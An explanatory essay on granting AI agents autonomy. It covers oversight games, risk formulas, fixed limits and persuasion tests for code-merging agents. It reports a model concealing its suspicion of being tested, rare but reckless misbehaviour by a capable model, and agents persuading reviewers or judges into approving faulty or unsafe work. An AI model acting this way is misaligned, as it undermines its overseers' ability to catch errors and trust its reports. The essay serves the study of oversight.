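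AISI considers testing whether a model will misbehave a much harder scientific problem than testing what it can do. Models that recognise tests make it harder still. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing, Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested but did not write this in its reasoning.

Even a real improvement in disposition may not make an agent safer. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as both its best-aligned model so far and the one that posed the greatest alignment risk. Yalvaçer discusses this puzzle in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*. The model rarely behaved badly, but when it did, it could be extremely capable and reckless.

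The risk formula shows how both descriptions can be true. Suppose an older agent makes a bad request 1% of the time, succeeds with 10% of those requests, and could cause $1 million of harm. The expected loss is $1,000. A newer agent makes bad requests only 0.2% of the time but succeeds with 30% of them, and its owner has given it permissions that would let it cause $5 million of harm. Its expected loss is $3,000, although it behaves badly only a fifth as often.

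A well-meaning agent can also misunderstand its situation. In a separate set of incidents that Anthropic has asked METR to investigate, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. An agent that would never knowingly harm a person could still harm someone it believes is simulated. An agent's disposition is therefore a good reason to choose it over another agent, but only a weak reason to remove a safeguard against disaster.

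### A limit that no test can raise

Some researchers would forbid the highest level of autonomy whatever the evidence about a particular agent. Mitchell and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems that can write and run their own code beyond constraints set in advance. Their scale grades agents by how much of the program the model controls:

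| Type of system | What the model controls | What people still control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple processor | Nothing beyond its own output | The whole program |
| Router | Which of several paths the program takes | What happens on each path |
| Tool call | Which tool to use and with what inputs | Which tools exist and what they do |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, in what order, and when to stop | Which tools exist |
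| Fully autonomous agent | New code that it writes and runs | Nothing |

Mitchell and colleagues compared the benefits and risks of agents for values such as privacy, safety and truthfulness. They concluded that risks to people grow as people give up control, and found no clear benefit from giving it up completely. They argue that people should also keep some control over artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most kinds of work), which its supporters hope could help with problems such as climate change and hunger.

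They also cite a false alarm from 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found the mistake. A fixed limit is most attractive in cases like this, where one error could be irreversible and no realistic number of tests could rule it out. An agent can't get around the limit by doing well on tests or building a good record.

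But the limit is little help to the payments company, because letting the agent merge a small fix alone involves only partial autonomy, as do all three of the company's tiers. The definition is also hard to apply to coding agents. They constantly write and run new code, so whether one counts as fully autonomous depends almost entirely on the constraints around it.

Keeping a person in control also depends on that person being able to resist the agent's persuasion if it is to protect people. In 1980, the staff could compare warning systems that didn't try to persuade them. If one of those systems had been able to argue that the others were broken, the same check might have been much weaker. A fixed limit guarantees that someone can refuse, but doesn't make them more likely to refuse when they should.

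### The Oversight Game

Under all of these approaches, someone must still decide at each step whether the agent should stop and ask. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models that decision as a game between an agent and a human. At each step, a pretrained model proposes an action. The agent chooses whether to "play" (act alone) or "ask", and the human simultaneously chooses whether to "trust" or "oversee".

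| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent plays | The proposed action goes ahead | The proposed action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | The proposed action goes ahead | The human can keep the action, replace it or shut the agent down |

The human can't stop an agent that plays. Overman and Bayati chose this rule deliberately, to study what would make an agent ask voluntarily. In the main version of the game, both players receive the same payoff at each step:

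payoff = −λ × (1 if the action is unsafe) − c_ask × (1 if the agent asks) − c_over × (1 if the human oversees)

Here λ is the penalty for an unsafe action, and the two c terms are the penalties for asking and overseeing. In one experiment, λ was 50 and each c was 0.1. If the proposed action has a chance p of being unsafe, the average penalty for acting without oversight is 50p. The total penalty for asking and overseeing is 0.2, assuming the human always prevents the unsafe action. Ignoring effects on later steps, the agent should ask whenever p is above 0.4% (0.2 ÷ 50).

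Overman and Bayati then prove that, under two conditions, an agent that gains by acting alone more often can't make the human worse off. One condition is that the game is a Markov potential game. This means that a single shared quantity, Φ, tracks what either player gains or loses by changing their own behaviour. Each player's total value V is then

V_agent = Φ + U_agent, where U_agent depends only on the human's behaviour

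V_human = Φ + U_human, where U_human depends only on the agent's behaviour

The other condition, called the ask-burden assumption, is that U_human doesn't fall when the agent switches from asking to playing. This means the human gets no separate benefit from being asked.

To prove this, suppose the agent gains by switching from asking to playing in some situation. The human's behaviour hasn't changed, so U_agent hasn't either, and the agent's gain must have come from a rise in Φ. The human benefits equally from that rise, and U_human hasn't fallen, so the human is at least as well off as before. The result is obvious when both players have identical payoffs, as in the main version, because the human gains whatever the agent gains.

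A persuasive agent undermines this argument by changing the human's behaviour, which the proof holds fixed. Suppose an action has a 10% chance of being unsafe, and the agent asks about it. If the human oversees, the human's loss is 0.2. If the agent talks the human into trusting it, the expected loss is 5.1 (0.1 for asking plus 10% of 50), so the human is 4.9 worse off. If the agent has a private reason to want the action, the human's change of mind would raise U_agent without raising Φ. The theorem doesn't cover this case, and the agent in the game can't send messages.

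If the agent has the same payoff as the human, it loses the same 4.9 and has no reason to mislead anyone. The guarantee then holds even if the agent is persuasive, but only because the agent's good disposition was assumed from the start. The agent could still persuade the human that an unsafe action is safe if it wrongly believes so itself.

The guarantee also weakens quickly when interests differ slightly. Overman and Bayati show that if each player's payoff can differ from a shared one by up to κ per step, the agent's switch to playing could lower the human's total payoff by as much as 4κ / (1 − γ), where γ is the weight each step gets relative to the one before. With κ at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, the loss could reach 40, almost as bad as an unsafe action. This is a worst case, but the effect of a small private incentive can add up over a long task.

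The experiments are still encouraging for agents that are merely unreliable. Overman and Bayati trained two language models, one as the agent and one as the human, on tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. On 30 test tasks, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, and the model in the human's role oversaw at almost the same rates. Training rewarded that model for preventing harm, and nobody tried to persuade it not to.

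Overman and Bayati designed the game for cases where people trust an agent too much or can't keep up with its decisions, rather than for a hostile agent. The payments company could use the game to decide when its agent should ask, then use a persuasion test to measure how much protection asking provides.

### Does the gate punish good explanations?

Persuasion is often useful. Reviewers sometimes reject good code because they misunderstand it, and an agent that can change their minds saves time. Persuading them takes skills that good teachers also use, such as choosing the relevant facts and anticipating doubts. A rule that gave agents less autonomy for having these skills could push developers towards agents that explain themselves badly, which would make the agents' work harder for reviewers to oversee.

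A strong objection to using a general persuasion score is that two agents can both be persuasive when only one of them makes reviewers worse at catching faults. Suppose reviewers who see only the code approve 80% of sound changes and 6% of faulty ones. Explanations from either agent raise approval of sound changes to 95%. But approval of faulty changes falls to 5% with the first agent's explanations and rises to 20% with the second's.

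The company can tell them apart by measuring how often an agent wins approval for something that deserves rejection:

harmful persuasion = P(reviewer approves after the explanation, given that they correctly rejected the change before it)

If reviewers correctly reject 94 of 100 faulty changes and the agent then persuades them to approve 14 of those 94, its rate is about 15%. *Gaming the Judge* uses a similar measure, the share of correct failure verdicts that a judge reverses after the agent's reasoning changes.

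In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, training on human approval made the models more convincing, but the student programmers' overall error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. A score that counted only approvals would have shown an improvement. On the reading questions, evaluators also became more likely to accept wrong answers with complete confidence, so asking them how sure they were wouldn't have solved the problem.

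Measuring harmful persuasion answers most of the objection, but the gate would still restrict some excellent explainers, because an agent that explains true things clearly may also be good at defending an honest mistake. Restricting them seems right if reviewers can't tell their mistakes from their good advice. The company's count of wrongly rejected sound changes also matters, because *Gaming the Judge* found that making judges harder to manipulate often made them worse at recognising real success. A company that measured only harmful persuasion wouldn't notice this.

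### Sole criterion, one input or veto

Suppose the payments company is deciding which of three agents may merge small fixes to internal tools without prior review. It could use the persuasion test as its only criterion. It could mark each agent out of ten on persuasion and on code quality, giving higher persuasion marks to agents that win fewer bad approvals, and require an average of six. Or it could keep its existing rule, which requires a good record on code quality and uses the persuasion test only as a veto. The figures are invented.

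| Agent | Faulty changes that reviewers approve | Merges that cause trouble | Marks for persuasion and code quality | Persuasion alone | Average of marks | Persuasion as a veto |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unpersuasive, poor programmer | 1% | 8% | 9 and 1 | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Persuasive, excellent programmer | 14% | 0.5% | 3 and 10 | Refused | Allowed | Refused |
| Unpersuasive, excellent programmer | 1.5% | 0.5% | 9 and 10 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

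Persuasive skill is a poor sole criterion for autonomy because an agent that programs badly could be allowed to merge code just because it is unpersuasive. Averaging scores for persuasion and track record avoids that mistake, but it lets a good record make up for a dangerous level of persuasive skill. This is especially risky if the record depends partly on reviewers whom the agent has persuaded.

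The risk formula combines the evidence better than an average does because it multiplies the factors. But the company would have to estimate a, the factor it knows least about. If q is 14% and the possible harm is $50,000, the expected loss per request is $70 when a is 1%, but only 70 cents when a is 0.01%. That hundredfold uncertainty in a affects the estimate far more than doubling or halving q would.

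A veto doesn't require an estimate of a. An agent can't overcome it with a good record, so it will sometimes hold back an agent that would never have misled anyone. The company can limit this by applying the veto only to permissions whose safety depends on a person the agent could influence.

For an internal tool, the company might let a long record of trouble-free merges override the veto, since the worst outcome is a morning of repairs. Doing the same for live payment code would be much harder to justify. To be 95% confident that fewer than one merge in 100,000 causes a disaster, the company would need about 300,000 merges with no disasters. At 300 merges a month, that would take more than 80 years.
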